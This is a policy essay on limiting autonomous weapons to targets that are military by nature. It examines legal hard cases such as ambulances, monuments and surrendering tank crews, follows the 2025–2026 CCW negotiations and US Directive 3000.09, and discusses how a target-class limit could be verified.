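An enemy tank driving to the front is a lawful target, and so is a radar that guides missiles. But an army ambulance may be built on the same hull as a troop carrier, a tank may be part of a war memorial, and a radar may also serve an airport. Each of these could match a listed class even though the law may protect it.

### From launch to strike

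Because users don't know which object an autonomous weapon will strike, the ICRC holds that they must judge every possible strike before they activate it. They can do that only if the legal status of the possible targets will probably stay the same until the strike.

Objects that are military by nature best meet this requirement, because their contribution to the enemy's fighting varies least. The ICRC adds that they are usually much easier to distinguish from civilian objects. For example, a merchant ship is unlikely to match the profile of a military submarine.

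The argument depends partly on when an attack begins. The ICRC says it begins when someone activates the weapon, and cites a treaty that applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac describe another approach, under which an attack begins when a person or object comes into direct danger, which could be as late as when the weapon selects its target.

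If the attack begins that late, only software can make the final judgement. Boulanin and his co-authors found that states disagree about whether the law allows this. Some think the answer depends on how well the software performs, while others think the law requires human judgement however good the software becomes. But both sides expect users to foresee whether a weapon could have unlawful effects, so both have a reason to prefer targets whose legal status is stable.

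A class belongs on the list only if its members have a stable military status and a distinctive appearance. An army lorry is military wherever it goes, but it may look just like a civilian one. A bridge is easy to recognise, but whether it is a military target depends on the enemy's plans. Warships and fighter jets generally pass both tests, and tanks do slightly less well. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, rejects much of the legal case against autonomous weapons but accepts that some anti-tank weapons may strike farm or construction machinery by mistake.

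### A tank may not be worth destroying

An object is legally a military objective only if it contributes to enemy military action and attacking it offers a military advantage. Membership of a class such as "tank" establishes at most the first condition. The Government of Canada's *Chapter 4*, part of an official handbook, requires the advantage to be "specific".

Suppose an army launches a tank-hunting munition that can search for six hours. Three hours later, the enemy brigade surrenders and parks its tanks, ready to hand them over. The tanks still match the target profile, but destroying them would gain the attacker nothing. On the ICRC's reading, they are no longer military objectives, because an object loses that status when destroying it no longer offers a definite advantage.

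In *Legitimate Military Objectives*, Dinstein holds that an object with an inherently military character is automatically a lawful target in wartime, even a deserted barracks. He also quotes two other lawyers who could not imagine a case in which an object helped one side's military action but destroying it would not benefit the other side.

This disagreement makes little difference for most tanks. A working tank in enemy hands could fight tomorrow, so destroying it nearly always brings a military advantage. Dinstein himself writes that attackers must judge the advantage in the circumstances at the time. The two views differ mainly over tanks that can no longer fight, or whose army has stopped fighting.

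The ICRC accepts classifying objects in advance only "to some extent", even if they are military by nature. A target-class limit therefore doesn't excuse users from considering what could change during the weapon's flight, or from calling it off if they can.

The second part of the definition is often easier to meet for radars. If an army sends loitering munitions against many radars to break up an air-defence system, the ICRC accepts that the army may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. Destroying a radar that matters little by itself can therefore still offer a military advantage.

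### No treaty says what is military by nature

Dinstein notes that no binding list of lawful targets exists, and offers a list of his own. Most lawyers would expect it to include tanks, artillery, warships and bases, but it also includes power plants that serve the military, main railway lines, major motorways and their bridges, and individual members of the armed forces.

If a treaty used only the phrase "military objectives by nature", a state that shared Dinstein's view could therefore program a weapon to attack motorway bridges or soldiers. The ICRC's proposal excludes soldiers, because it refers to objects and would separately prohibit targeting people, but it does not exclude bridges. Naming the permitted classes would close this gap. Dinstein recommends a similar approach to the general definition of military objectives, combining an abstract statement with concrete examples, because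 he thinks the abstract wording alone gives commanders no workable test.

The United States has long argued that armies may attack economic goods that sustain an enemy's war effort. Its example is the raw cotton that Union forces destroyed in the American Civil War because cotton sales paid for Confederate arms. Dinstein thinks this argument goes too far. The ICRC's limit, though vaguely worded, would keep autonomous weapons out of this dispute. They could not attack cotton even if the US argument is right, because cotton isn't military by nature.

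### Radars that also serve airports

Civilian and military controllers often use the same radars. In the United States, for example, the air force and the civil aviation authority share a network of long-range radars. The law has no separate category for shared objects. If a radar helps the enemy direct fighters or missiles, and destroying it offers a definite advantage, it is a military objective even if airliners also depend on it.

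The attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians. The ICRC counts reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, which would include the danger to an airliner when its controllers suddenly lose track of it.

Radars shared by military and civilian users are harder to classify. A radar that an air force built for air defence and later opened to civilian controllers is probably military by nature. An airport radar that also sends its data to the air force is military only by use, and becomes purely civilian again when it stops sending the data. The ICRC's limit would allow an autonomous weapon to attack the air-defence radar but not the airport one.

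A radio seeker can't detect where a radar's data go, so it can't tell whether civilians use them. Restricting the list to radars that guide missiles would avoid most of the problem, because civilians have no use for those radars.

### Armoured vehicles that the law protects

Some armoured vehicles are not lawful targets at all, unless somebody misuses them:

| Vehicle | What the law protects | When the vehicle loses protection | What a camera could look for |
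|---|---|---|---|
| Army ambulance | The vehicle, medical staff and patients | Someone uses it to harm the enemy, normally after a warning | Red cross or red crescent |
| UN peacekeepers' troop carrier | The vehicle and peacekeepers, as civilians | The peacekeepers use it to take part in the fighting | White paint and "UN" lettering |
| Police armoured car | The vehicle and officers, as civilians | The police use it in the fighting, or join the armed forces | Police colours and lettering |
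| Journalists' armoured car | The vehicle and journalists, as civilians | Someone uses it for military action | "PRESS" lettering, often on a civilian model |

Ambulances are the hardest case, because many armies have used the M113, an American troop carrier, both to take soldiers into battle and as an ambulance. An enemy M113 ambulance would pass a check on the type of vehicle or on the army it belongs to. The law still protects it, even if mud hides the red cross, because the emblem only helps others to recognise a protection that already exists.

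A vehicle's legal status can also change within hours. If a commander assigns an ordinary troop carrier exclusively to collecting the wounded for an afternoon, the law protects the vehicle during that time. If it carries wounded soldiers together with ammunition for the front, it remains a lawful target, although the wounded keep their own protection. This weakens the ICRC's argument as it applies to troop carriers, which the ICRC lists as examples of objects that are military by nature.

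A peacekeepers' troop carrier is military in design but contributes nothing to the enemy's military action, so it fails the first part of the definition. A recognition model that uses only shape can't account for this. The UN can tell both armies where its convoys are, but a weapon already in the air may not receive the information.

Police are armed civilians, and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems Q and A* points out that they remain protected against direct attack. In Ukraine, police teams known as White Angels use armoured vehicles to evacuate people from towns near the front. A state may incorporate an armed police force into its armed forces if it notifies the other side, but a camera can't detect whether it has done so. Journalists riding in an army's troop carrier don't protect the vehicle from attack, but they remain civilians, so the attacker has to take the danger to them into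 account.

Attackers who are unsure whether a vehicle is a lawful target are supposed not to attack it. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its legal manual to clarify that attackers must presume people and objects to be protected unless the available information shows otherwise (US Department of Defense, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*). In an autonomous weapon, the confidence threshold largely determines how much doubt prevents an attack, and someone sets that threshold before anyone has seen the vehicle.

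Some armoured vehicles are ambulances or belong to peacekeepers, police forces or journalists, but few of these are tanks. A list that permits attacks on tanks, rather than on all armoured vehicles, therefore excludes nearly all of them.

### Abandoned tanks, captured tanks and monuments

Crews abandon tanks that break down, run out of fuel or get stuck in mud. An abandoned tank remains a lawful target if the enemy could recover and repair it, because destroying it then offers a military advantage. Striking a burnt-out hull usually offers none and mostly just wastes a weapon, but it could also harm people who have gathered around the wreck. In 2022, for example, Ukrainian farmers towed away abandoned Russian armour with their tractors, and the authorities displayed wrecked Russian tanks in central Kyiv, where crowds came to see them.

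Telling friendly tanks from hostile ones is even harder because soldiers can capture an enemy tank and use it themselves while the weapon is in the air. Once Ukrainian soldiers start using a captured Russian T-72, Russia may lawfully attack it.

A tank displayed as a monument is a civilian object because it contributes nothing to the fighting, and a few memorials may have extra protection as cultural property. But a tank can lose this civilian status. In June 2014, separatists in the eastern Ukrainian town of Kostiantynivka restarted a Second World War-era tank that had served as a monument and drove it away. It became a lawful target again once they put it to military use.

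In all these cases, whether the tank is a lawful target depends on whether it can fight, and for whom. Sensors can find clues about whether it can fight, but seldom about whom it would fight for. A weapon that attacked only moving tanks would spare monuments, wrecks and most abandoned vehicles. But it would miss a tank waiting in ambush, and it might strike one that a farmer was towing.

### Crews who surrender

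Surrender protects a tank's crew from attack, but not the tank. Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, nobody may attack soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, as long as they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape. Wood stresses that the intention must be clear, since the enemy can't be expected to guess it. Infantry can do this by laying down their weapons and raising their hands, ships by lowering their flags, and aircraft by waggling their wings.

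Tank crews have no agreed signal for surrender. In January 1991, Iraqi tanks approached the Saudi town of Khafji with their turrets facing backwards, then turned them forward when the fighting began. Some reports called this a false surrender, but the Pentagon concluded that a reversed turret was not a recognised sign of surrender. States disagree even about the white flag. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France say it signals surrender, while Canada and the United States say it signals a wish to negotiate.

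A crew inside a working tank can open fire at any moment, so the clearest way for them to surrender is to climb out with their hands up. The law then protects them. If the attacker's troops are about to capture the tank, destroying it may no longer offer a military advantage. But a weapon limited to tanks would still identify it as a target, and the blast could kill the crew standing beside it.

Designers could make the weapon abort its attack whenever its camera detects people outside the tank, but enemy infantry could then protect a tank by riding on it. Wood accepts that surrendering crews and wounded soldiers near vehicles pose a problem for weapons that attack equipment, but doesn't think it is insurmountable. A radar-homing weapon can't recognise surrender, although it will lose its target if the crew switches off the radar.

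Soldiers who escape from a burning tank without surrendering are still lawful targets unless they are too badly wounded to defend themselves. Additional Protocol I protects airmen who parachute from an aircraft in distress but has no such rule for tank crews. A weapon limited to tanks would not target these soldiers, so here the limit gives them more protection than the law requires.

### The people inside and nearby

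A T-72 has a crew of three, and a troop carrier may hold ten people or more. If the people inside are enemy soldiers, their deaths don't count as incidental harm, because the law allows the attacker to target them. But some of the ethical objections to machines killing people still apply. The ICRC (2021) quoted its earlier study with SIPRI, which noted that these concerns could also arise over military vehicles, aircraft and buildings with people inside.

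The law prohibits an attack on a tank or radar if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A target list is not enough to apply this rule, because it doesn't distinguish a tank in an empty field from an identical one beside a block of flats, where a strike would probably kill five residents. Whether five deaths would be excessive depends on what the tank is doing, since destroying a tank that is shelling the attacker's troops brings a much greater military advantage than destroying one that is waiting for spare parts.

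Users of an autonomous weapon have to make this judgement before they know where the tank will be, which is one reason the ICRC wants to limit these weapons to situations without civilians.

Users must also take feasible precautions. The ICRC thinks the law may require them to use another available weapon if it would let a person call off the strike and this would reduce the harm to civilians. The proportionality rule mentions only civilians, and lawyers disagree about whether attackers must also weigh the expected deaths of wounded and surrendered soldiers.

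### Should weapons be allowed to target people?

Attacking enemy soldiers is lawful. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2015) quotes the ICRC's own commentary, which says that members of armed forces "may be attacked at any time". The ICRC opposes autonomous weapons that target people because it objects to the means of attack.

Its main reason is that a person's legal status can change within seconds and may depend on facts that no sensor measures. One of its examples is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The law protects him from attack if he wants to sell them for his own profit, but he is a lawful target during the theft if he is stealing them for the enemy, and a camera might not show which he is doing.

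The ICRC also warns that large numbers of weapons unable to recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers could leave no survivors, and the law prohibits fighting on the basis that there will be none. The ICRC cites the treaty banning anti-personnel mines as a precedent, because that treaty left anti-vehicle mines lawful.

Brehm's paper for Article 36 adds objections that would remain even with better sensors. A person can choose to spare an enemy soldier even when killing him would be lawful, but a commander who builds the decision into software gives up that choice. Target profiles might also treat men of military age as fighters. Armies could try to avoid mistakes by clearing civilians out of an area, but anyone who stayed behind might then have to prove that they were not a target. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, also opposes autonomous weapons, even if they follow the rules of war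 better than people do.

Brehm doesn't think a ban on targeting people would be enough, because many of her objections also apply to weapons that attack objects. She accepts that those weapons may be justifiable in limited circumstances.

Opponents of new rules reply that existing law is sufficient. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, argues that if these weapons can't meet the law's standards, they are already unlawful and no ban is needed. The ICRC partly agrees, since it derives its proposals from existing law, but it points out that states disagree about what that law requires. That disagreement has lasted more than a decade, which is a good reason to put the requirements into explicit rules.

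Wood argues that a weapon that targets people can be the more humane choice. He imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilian staff among the soldiers. The target is so important that up to 20 civilian deaths would not be excessive. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An autonomous quadcopter with a gun would kill the soldiers, but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the quadcopter must be too, and that the duty to minimise civilian harm would oblige the commander to use it.

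Wood and the ICRC disagree about what counts as an attack. Wood holds that the commander directs one attack at the command centre and the quadcopter only carries out a process, so the death of the cleaner with the mop is incidental, like the deaths a bomb would cause. The ICRC considers each person the weapon selects to be the object of a separate attack, so killing the cleaner was an attack on a civilian.

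The same disagreement applies to weapons that search for tanks. If Wood is right, an army may use one that will probably hit a few bulldozers by mistake, provided the expected harm isn't excessive and the army could not feasibly use a less harmful weapon. If the ICRC is right, launching it where such mistakes are foreseeable is an indiscriminate attack, so a target-class limit is much closer to something the law already requires.

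In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller want researchers to compare how well soldiers and machines distinguish targets, and complain that nobody has done so systematically. They report that friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles destroyed in the 1991 Gulf War, or 77%. That percentage is high partly because Iraqi forces destroyed so few, so it isn't an error rate for American gunners. But it is useful evidence against the assumption that soldiers see accurately and reason calmly, which Heller (2023) finds behind nearly every objection to autonomous weapons.

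A piloted drone is often a better comparison than a bomb, though. In Ukraine, pilots pick out individual soldiers through a drone's camera and can turn the drone away if they see a mistake in time. A piloted quadcopter in Wood's command centre might kill fewer civilians than either of his options, since a person would probably recognise a mop. His argument is more persuasive if the building's walls or enemy jamming would cut the pilot's link to the drone.

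## Who wants this limit in international rules, and what have states agreed?

The ICRC is the main advocate of an international rule that would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. The UN expert group's December 2025 draft included a looser version, but the group's final report almost certainly leaves it out. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that regulates particular weapons in separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

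### Mines and cluster munitions

Two earlier treaties also restrict weapons according to what they can attack. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits mines designed to be exploded by the "presence, proximity or contact of a person", but it still allows mines that react to vehicles.

Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million antipersonnel mines, and most of the countries that used to make them have stopped. But the treaty doesn't require anti-vehicle mines to distinguish a tank from a bus, and most can't. CCW parties tried to agree on tighter rules for anti-vehicle mines and gave up in 2006. A rule that limited autonomous weapons only to attacking vehicles would leave civilian drivers in the same danger of being mistaken for military targets.

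Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty also disagree about anti-vehicle mines with fuzes so sensitive that a person can set them off. Some consider these mines banned because a person can trigger them, while others judge them by their intended target. The same dispute could arise over an autonomous anti-vehicle weapon whose target profile also matched a person on a motorcycle.

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the treaty. Al-Monitor (2026) links recent European withdrawals to Russian threats. Even a clear and successful limit on targets may not last once its members expect to be invaded.

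The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions, but it exempts a munition that meets five conditions. The munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms. Each submunition must be designed to "detect and engage a single target object" and have an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

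This exemption covers the SMArt and BONUS artillery shells, so Germany, France and Sweden could join the treaty without giving them up. The American CBU-105 bomb also releases submunitions that search for vehicles, but parties may not use it because its 40 submunitions are too many and too light.

The condition about a single target object rules out submunitions that explode wherever they land. It doesn't limit the kind of object, since a bus is also a single object, and the treaty sets no maximum false-alarm rate. Much of the protection comes from the limit on the number of submunitions, because a shell carrying two can hit at most two wrong objects.

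### How the proposal reached the draft

In May 2021 the ICRC called for new binding rules to ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. One proposed restriction would limit the types of target, for example to military objectives by nature. The others covered the area, duration and scale of use, the presence of civilians, and human supervision.

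In its 2023 report, the expert group said states should limit the types of targets a weapon can engage, as well as the duration and scope of its operation, according to *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Digital Watch's summary of the group's reports. The group did not name any permitted class of target, so a state could comply by choosing almost any list.

That October the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president jointly called for a treaty by 2026, with restrictions including limits on types of target.

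From 2024 the group worked on the rolling text, a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised between and during sessions. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from the May 2025 version (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The ICRC cites a paragraph of that version as an earlier form of its by-nature rule. But the 42 countries endorsed the draft as a starting point, so their support doesn't show that each of them wanted this rule.

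### "Types of targets" and "military objects"

Under paragraph III.7.B of the December 2025 draft, states should make sure that users can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of targets. States should also keep weapons within a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects", under paragraph III.7.E.

Under the first paragraph, the target list is a way to make the weapon predictable. A state that lists "vehicles" as targets but uses the weapon only in an empty desert could argue that it has complied. The second paragraph would prohibit that list everywhere, because most vehicles are not military.

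However, "military objects", unlike "military objectives", is not a defined term in the law of war. Lawyers could therefore read III.7.E in at least two ways:

| Possible target | "Military objects" means any object that is a military objective | "Military objects" means objects that are military by nature |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | Allowed | Allowed |
| Civilian lorry carrying enemy troops | Allowed | Not allowed |
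| Hotel where enemy troops are staying | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Soldier on foot | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Read broadly, the paragraph adds no new limit on which objects armies may attack, since existing law already restricts them to military objectives. Its main effect would be to exclude soldiers, who are not objects. A state that wanted to target soldiers could reply that the drafters meant "military objectives", a term lawyers often use for enemy soldiers too.

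The ICRC's wording would settle most of this. It is also narrower than the broad reading of III.7.E, because it excludes the lorry and the hotel.

Both paragraphs were recommendations, as states "should" ensure human judgement and control through these and other measures. The ICRC wants a binding treaty.

### The ICRC asks for the rule back

The chair revised the section containing both paragraphs during the March 2026 session. The draft of the group's final report that he circulated on 7 July no longer included the restriction to military objects. In August, the ICRC objected that its removal, together with the lack of any ban on targeting people, would "significantly undermine" the draft's effectiveness. The ICRC didn't name any state that had asked for the deletion. The decision was formally the chair's, but he was looking for a text that all 128 parties could accept.

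The ICRC proposed two additions. One would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The other would ban those triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, a phrase from the Mine Ban Treaty. The ban would cover weapons either designed or used this way, so a state couldn't avoid it by pointing to the designers' intentions, as some do with sensitive anti-vehicle mines.

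The ICRC urged states to adopt the draft and start negotiating even without these additions. This made sense tactically, because insisting on the by-nature rule could have blocked the whole text. It also meant states could leave the rule out and still have the ICRC's support for starting negotiations.

### What the final report kept

On 3 September the chair presented another revision. The main changes he listed did not include restoring the by-nature rule. Switzerland called the text a possible "landing zone" and warned against diluting it further, and Canada was ready to accept it as it stood. The American delegate was polite about the text but wanted to go through its legal language, according to the UN's automatic transcript.

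The last day went badly for supporters of stronger rules. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported for Reuters that diplomats doubted there would be any agreement. The Washington Post later described a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and no campaigners present, in which American and Russian diplomats cut much of the text. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up, according to 谭 (2026), who summarised the Post's article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*.

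IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports that one of the deleted safeguards would have required people to review targets selected by AI. The United States and Russia had the requirements for predictable and reliable operation removed too. Those requirements could have led states to ask how often a weapon limited to tanks mistakes a tractor for one.

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) adds that the final version no longer refers to design and development. If the text covers only use, a state could more easily argue that it need only give orders to the soldiers who launch the weapon, and need not build any limit into the sensor or software.

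The looser limit on types of targets seems to have survived, though the evidence is indirect. Late on 4 September, Türkiye's delegate referred to the paragraph on mission parameters as 36(d), the letter it would have had if the measures before it in the draft, including the limit on types of targets, were still there. Neither Human Rights Watch nor the summaries of the Post's article list this limit among the deletions. But delegations kept editing for several hours after Türkiye spoke, and could have removed the limit before they adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September.

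### Weapons that the definition covers

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report also defines the weapons that any future rules would apply to. The definition covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can pick out and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without an operator intervening.

A weapon falls outside this definition if the people planning the attack have chosen a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, but limiting it to tanks is not enough. The chair explained shortly before the adoption that a class of targets is not a specific group. On 31 August, Nigeria supported adding the word "specific" for clarity, according to a United Nations transcript.

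The United States had drawn a similar line in *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), between weapons that carry out an operator's intent to strike a specific target or target group and weapons that select targets the operator had not expressly intended to strike. Without the chair's explanation, there could have been a large loophole, because a state might have called "all enemy tanks in this district" a target group and claimed that its tank-hunting drones were not autonomous.

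The chair also stressed that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone with an optional autonomous mode should therefore fall under it when an army uses the drone, even if an operator normally picks the targets.

A state could still use the reference to loss of life to argue that a gun that can hit only incoming missiles is not lethal. The argument would be weaker for a radar-hunting drone, because radars often have crews nearby.

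Sari raises another difficulty in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, but the final draft requires only that the components operate together. Sari doubts the chair's view that the two wordings are equivalent. In a network of sensors, computers and weapons, one component may detect a vehicle, another label it and a third attack it, and these roles can change during a battle. Sari thinks it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination of components counts as the weapon. Under a target-class limit, the list of permitted targets might then be on a computer far from the drone.

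### Why governments disagree

Russia opposes new restrictions of any kind. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said that existing law applies fully to weapons with AI and that he saw no convincing reason to add to it. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control (the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). On this view, a state may choose to adopt a target-class limit, but other states should not require it to.

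The United States objects partly on grounds of legal accuracy. On 3 September its delegate asked for the text to state legal principles correctly and, because states belong to different treaties, to mark clearly anything that is not already law. The by-nature rule does not match existing law, which lets an army attack a lorry while it is carrying enemy troops. That is a reason not to present the rule as existing law, but states could still adopt it openly as a new obligation.

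Pakistan made a related argument in March. It said states should judge safeguards by whether they meet this century's challenges, not by whether the wording already appears in the law (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). At the same session, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations found that too weak. "Good faith" would shift attention to the user's intentions, but a well-meaning user can still launch a weapon that is poor at recognising targets.

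Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it did not want its agreement taken as proof that the protocol's rules bind it anyway. Its delegate told the United Nations meeting that references to human control should not require constant direct control of a weapon. She also repeated that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty, and that the report should not restrict legitimate research and industry. Türkiye also has a commercial interest in this position, because it makes and exports armed drones.

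Austria wants a binding protocol. Its main argument is that without common rules each state will interpret the law in its own way. The dispute over "military objects" shows how far those interpretations could diverge. At the preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but still thought the agreed text a solid basis for negotiation. Britain and China both welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate, but neither called for a treaty.

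Campaign groups mostly prioritise human control and a ban on targeting people over a list of permitted objects. Human Rights Watch called the final report "significantly watered down" but, like Austria, considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. It counted 76 states that supported starting treaty negotiations, including 70 that were parties to the CCW and therefore had a say in the decision. Those 70 are a majority of the 128 parties, but few of the states supporting negotiations have published a position on the by-nature rule.

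### November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November for the Review Conference, which decides on the treaty's future work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a set of rules. A plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week, according to Løvold, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

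The majority then gave way in stages, accepting first an instrument with binding and non-binding elements instead of a "protocol", and then an instrument of unspecified kind. In the text at about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus.

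The loss of that phrase matters because a target-class limit is a restriction. States can still propose one, but the mandate does not commit them to including any restrictions. The instrument could be a binding protocol, a political declaration or a collection of good practices.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives 2028 as the target date. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that people could take a more pessimistic view. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said it meant "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Fihn's description seems more accurate on target limits, since the expert group had already spent three years drafting elements of an instrument.

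Stop Killer Robots (2026) had pointed out in August that states do not need consensus for a negotiating mandate. Article 8 of the CCW lets a majority of the parties call a conference on new protocols. A majority of the 128 parties is 65, and Human Rights Watch counted 70 as supporting negotiations. States could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the treaties on mines and cluster munitions.

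Either route would be much easier without Russia and the United States, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Neither country has joined the Mine Ban Treaty or the Convention on Cluster Munitions. A by-nature rule adopted without them could still influence manufacturers and allies, but it would not apply to Russia's V2U drones.

### American rules on materiel

The best-known national policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and it does distinguish between people and materiel, meaning military equipment. Under the 2023 version, most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Some weapons that attack only materiel are exempt:

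| Weapon | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | No |
| Supervised weapon that defends an uncrewed vessel against attacking drones | No |
| Autonomous jammer that disrupts a radar without destroying it | No |
| Loitering munition that searches for tanks or radars and destroys them | Yes |
| Weapon that selects and attacks soldiers | Yes |

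A weapon limited to materiel is therefore exempt from the review only if it is also defensive and supervised, or if it uses only non-lethal, non-physical force such as jamming. These exemptions cover cases where targets are fairly easy to recognise or mistakes do less damage. Few civilian objects resemble an incoming missile, for instance, though the Tornado shot down in 2003 was mistaken for one.

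The directive doesn't prohibit weapons that target people or limit other weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. For example, officials could approve a weapon for attacking requisitioned lorries if they judged that it complied with the directive's standards and the law of war. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update to the policy within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September, according to 谭's article. Several of the directive's provisions resemble the safeguards that American diplomats had removed in Geneva. If the new version drops these provisions too, the exemptions for materiel could become broader, or they could lose their purpose because the review they exempt weapons from would no longer exist.

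The directive also affects private contracts. Varella quotes the reported wording of an agreement under which OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation "or Department policy requires human control". Weakening the directive would therefore weaken that clause, even if the contract stayed the same.

Other governments' public policies mostly concern human involvement. Britain opposes weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", and Ukraine's current rules require a person to verify the target. In 2022, China proposed banning weapons that combine several features, including lethality, a complete lack of human control and no means of stopping them once launched. Any of these policies could allow or forbid a weapon limited to tanks, depending on how people supervise it.

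### Could anyone check?

Inspectors could check some limits on autonomous weapons by examining the hardware, much as they can count mines in a warehouse or weigh the submunitions in a shell. If a rule allowed weapons to find targets only with a radio receiver, for example, inspectors could open several and look for cameras. But that rule would be too narrow for most armies because it would exclude every weapon that targets tanks.

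A list of target classes in a weapon's software is much harder to check, because nobody can see it from outside. Inspectors could ask for the software, but Türkiye has ruled out any duty to share source code or training data, and other manufacturing countries would probably refuse too.

They could instead test the weapon without looking inside it. The owner would disarm some drones and fly them over tanks, buses, tractors and ambulances, while inspectors recorded which objects the drones accepted as targets. This would quickly expose a drone that accepted every vehicle as a target. But measuring a very low false-alarm rate would take thousands of trials, and the test would show rivals which tanks the weapon fails to recognise.

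After a successful test, the owner could register a fingerprint of the software, a short string calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Inspectors could later compare it with the fingerprints of the software on drones picked at random from a large stock. If all 59 drones in a sample matched, the inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the stock had different software, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Inspectors wouldn't need to read the software's code, which should make the method easier for manufacturers to accept.

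The fingerprint would have to come from a trustworthy device, since altered software could report the old fingerprint. It would need to cover the recognition model, the threshold and the target list. Every retrained model would need a new test and a new fingerprint, so an army that updates its drones every two weeks would create a lot of work for inspectors. A match would show only what was on the drone on the day of the inspection, and soldiers could load different software the night before an attack.

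In wartime, most of the evidence would come from wreckage. Ukrainian specialists learned much about the V2U by taking captured drones apart. An intact computer might also contain the target list and a record of the last flight. Makers can encrypt this information or have the drone erase it, but a treaty could require them to keep a protected log for investigators. If the list was stored on another computer in the network, the wreck might contain no trace of it.

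The pattern of strikes is weaker evidence. Dozens of strikes on buses would make an isolated recognition error less plausible, but investigators would still need the software or the operators' records to tell whether the weapon's target list included buses or its recognition model mistook them for permitted targets.

Outsiders can monitor limits on area and time more easily, because radar or witnesses can show that a drone flew beyond its permitted zone. But the enemy would have to know the zone to detect a violation, and few commanders would announce it before an attack.
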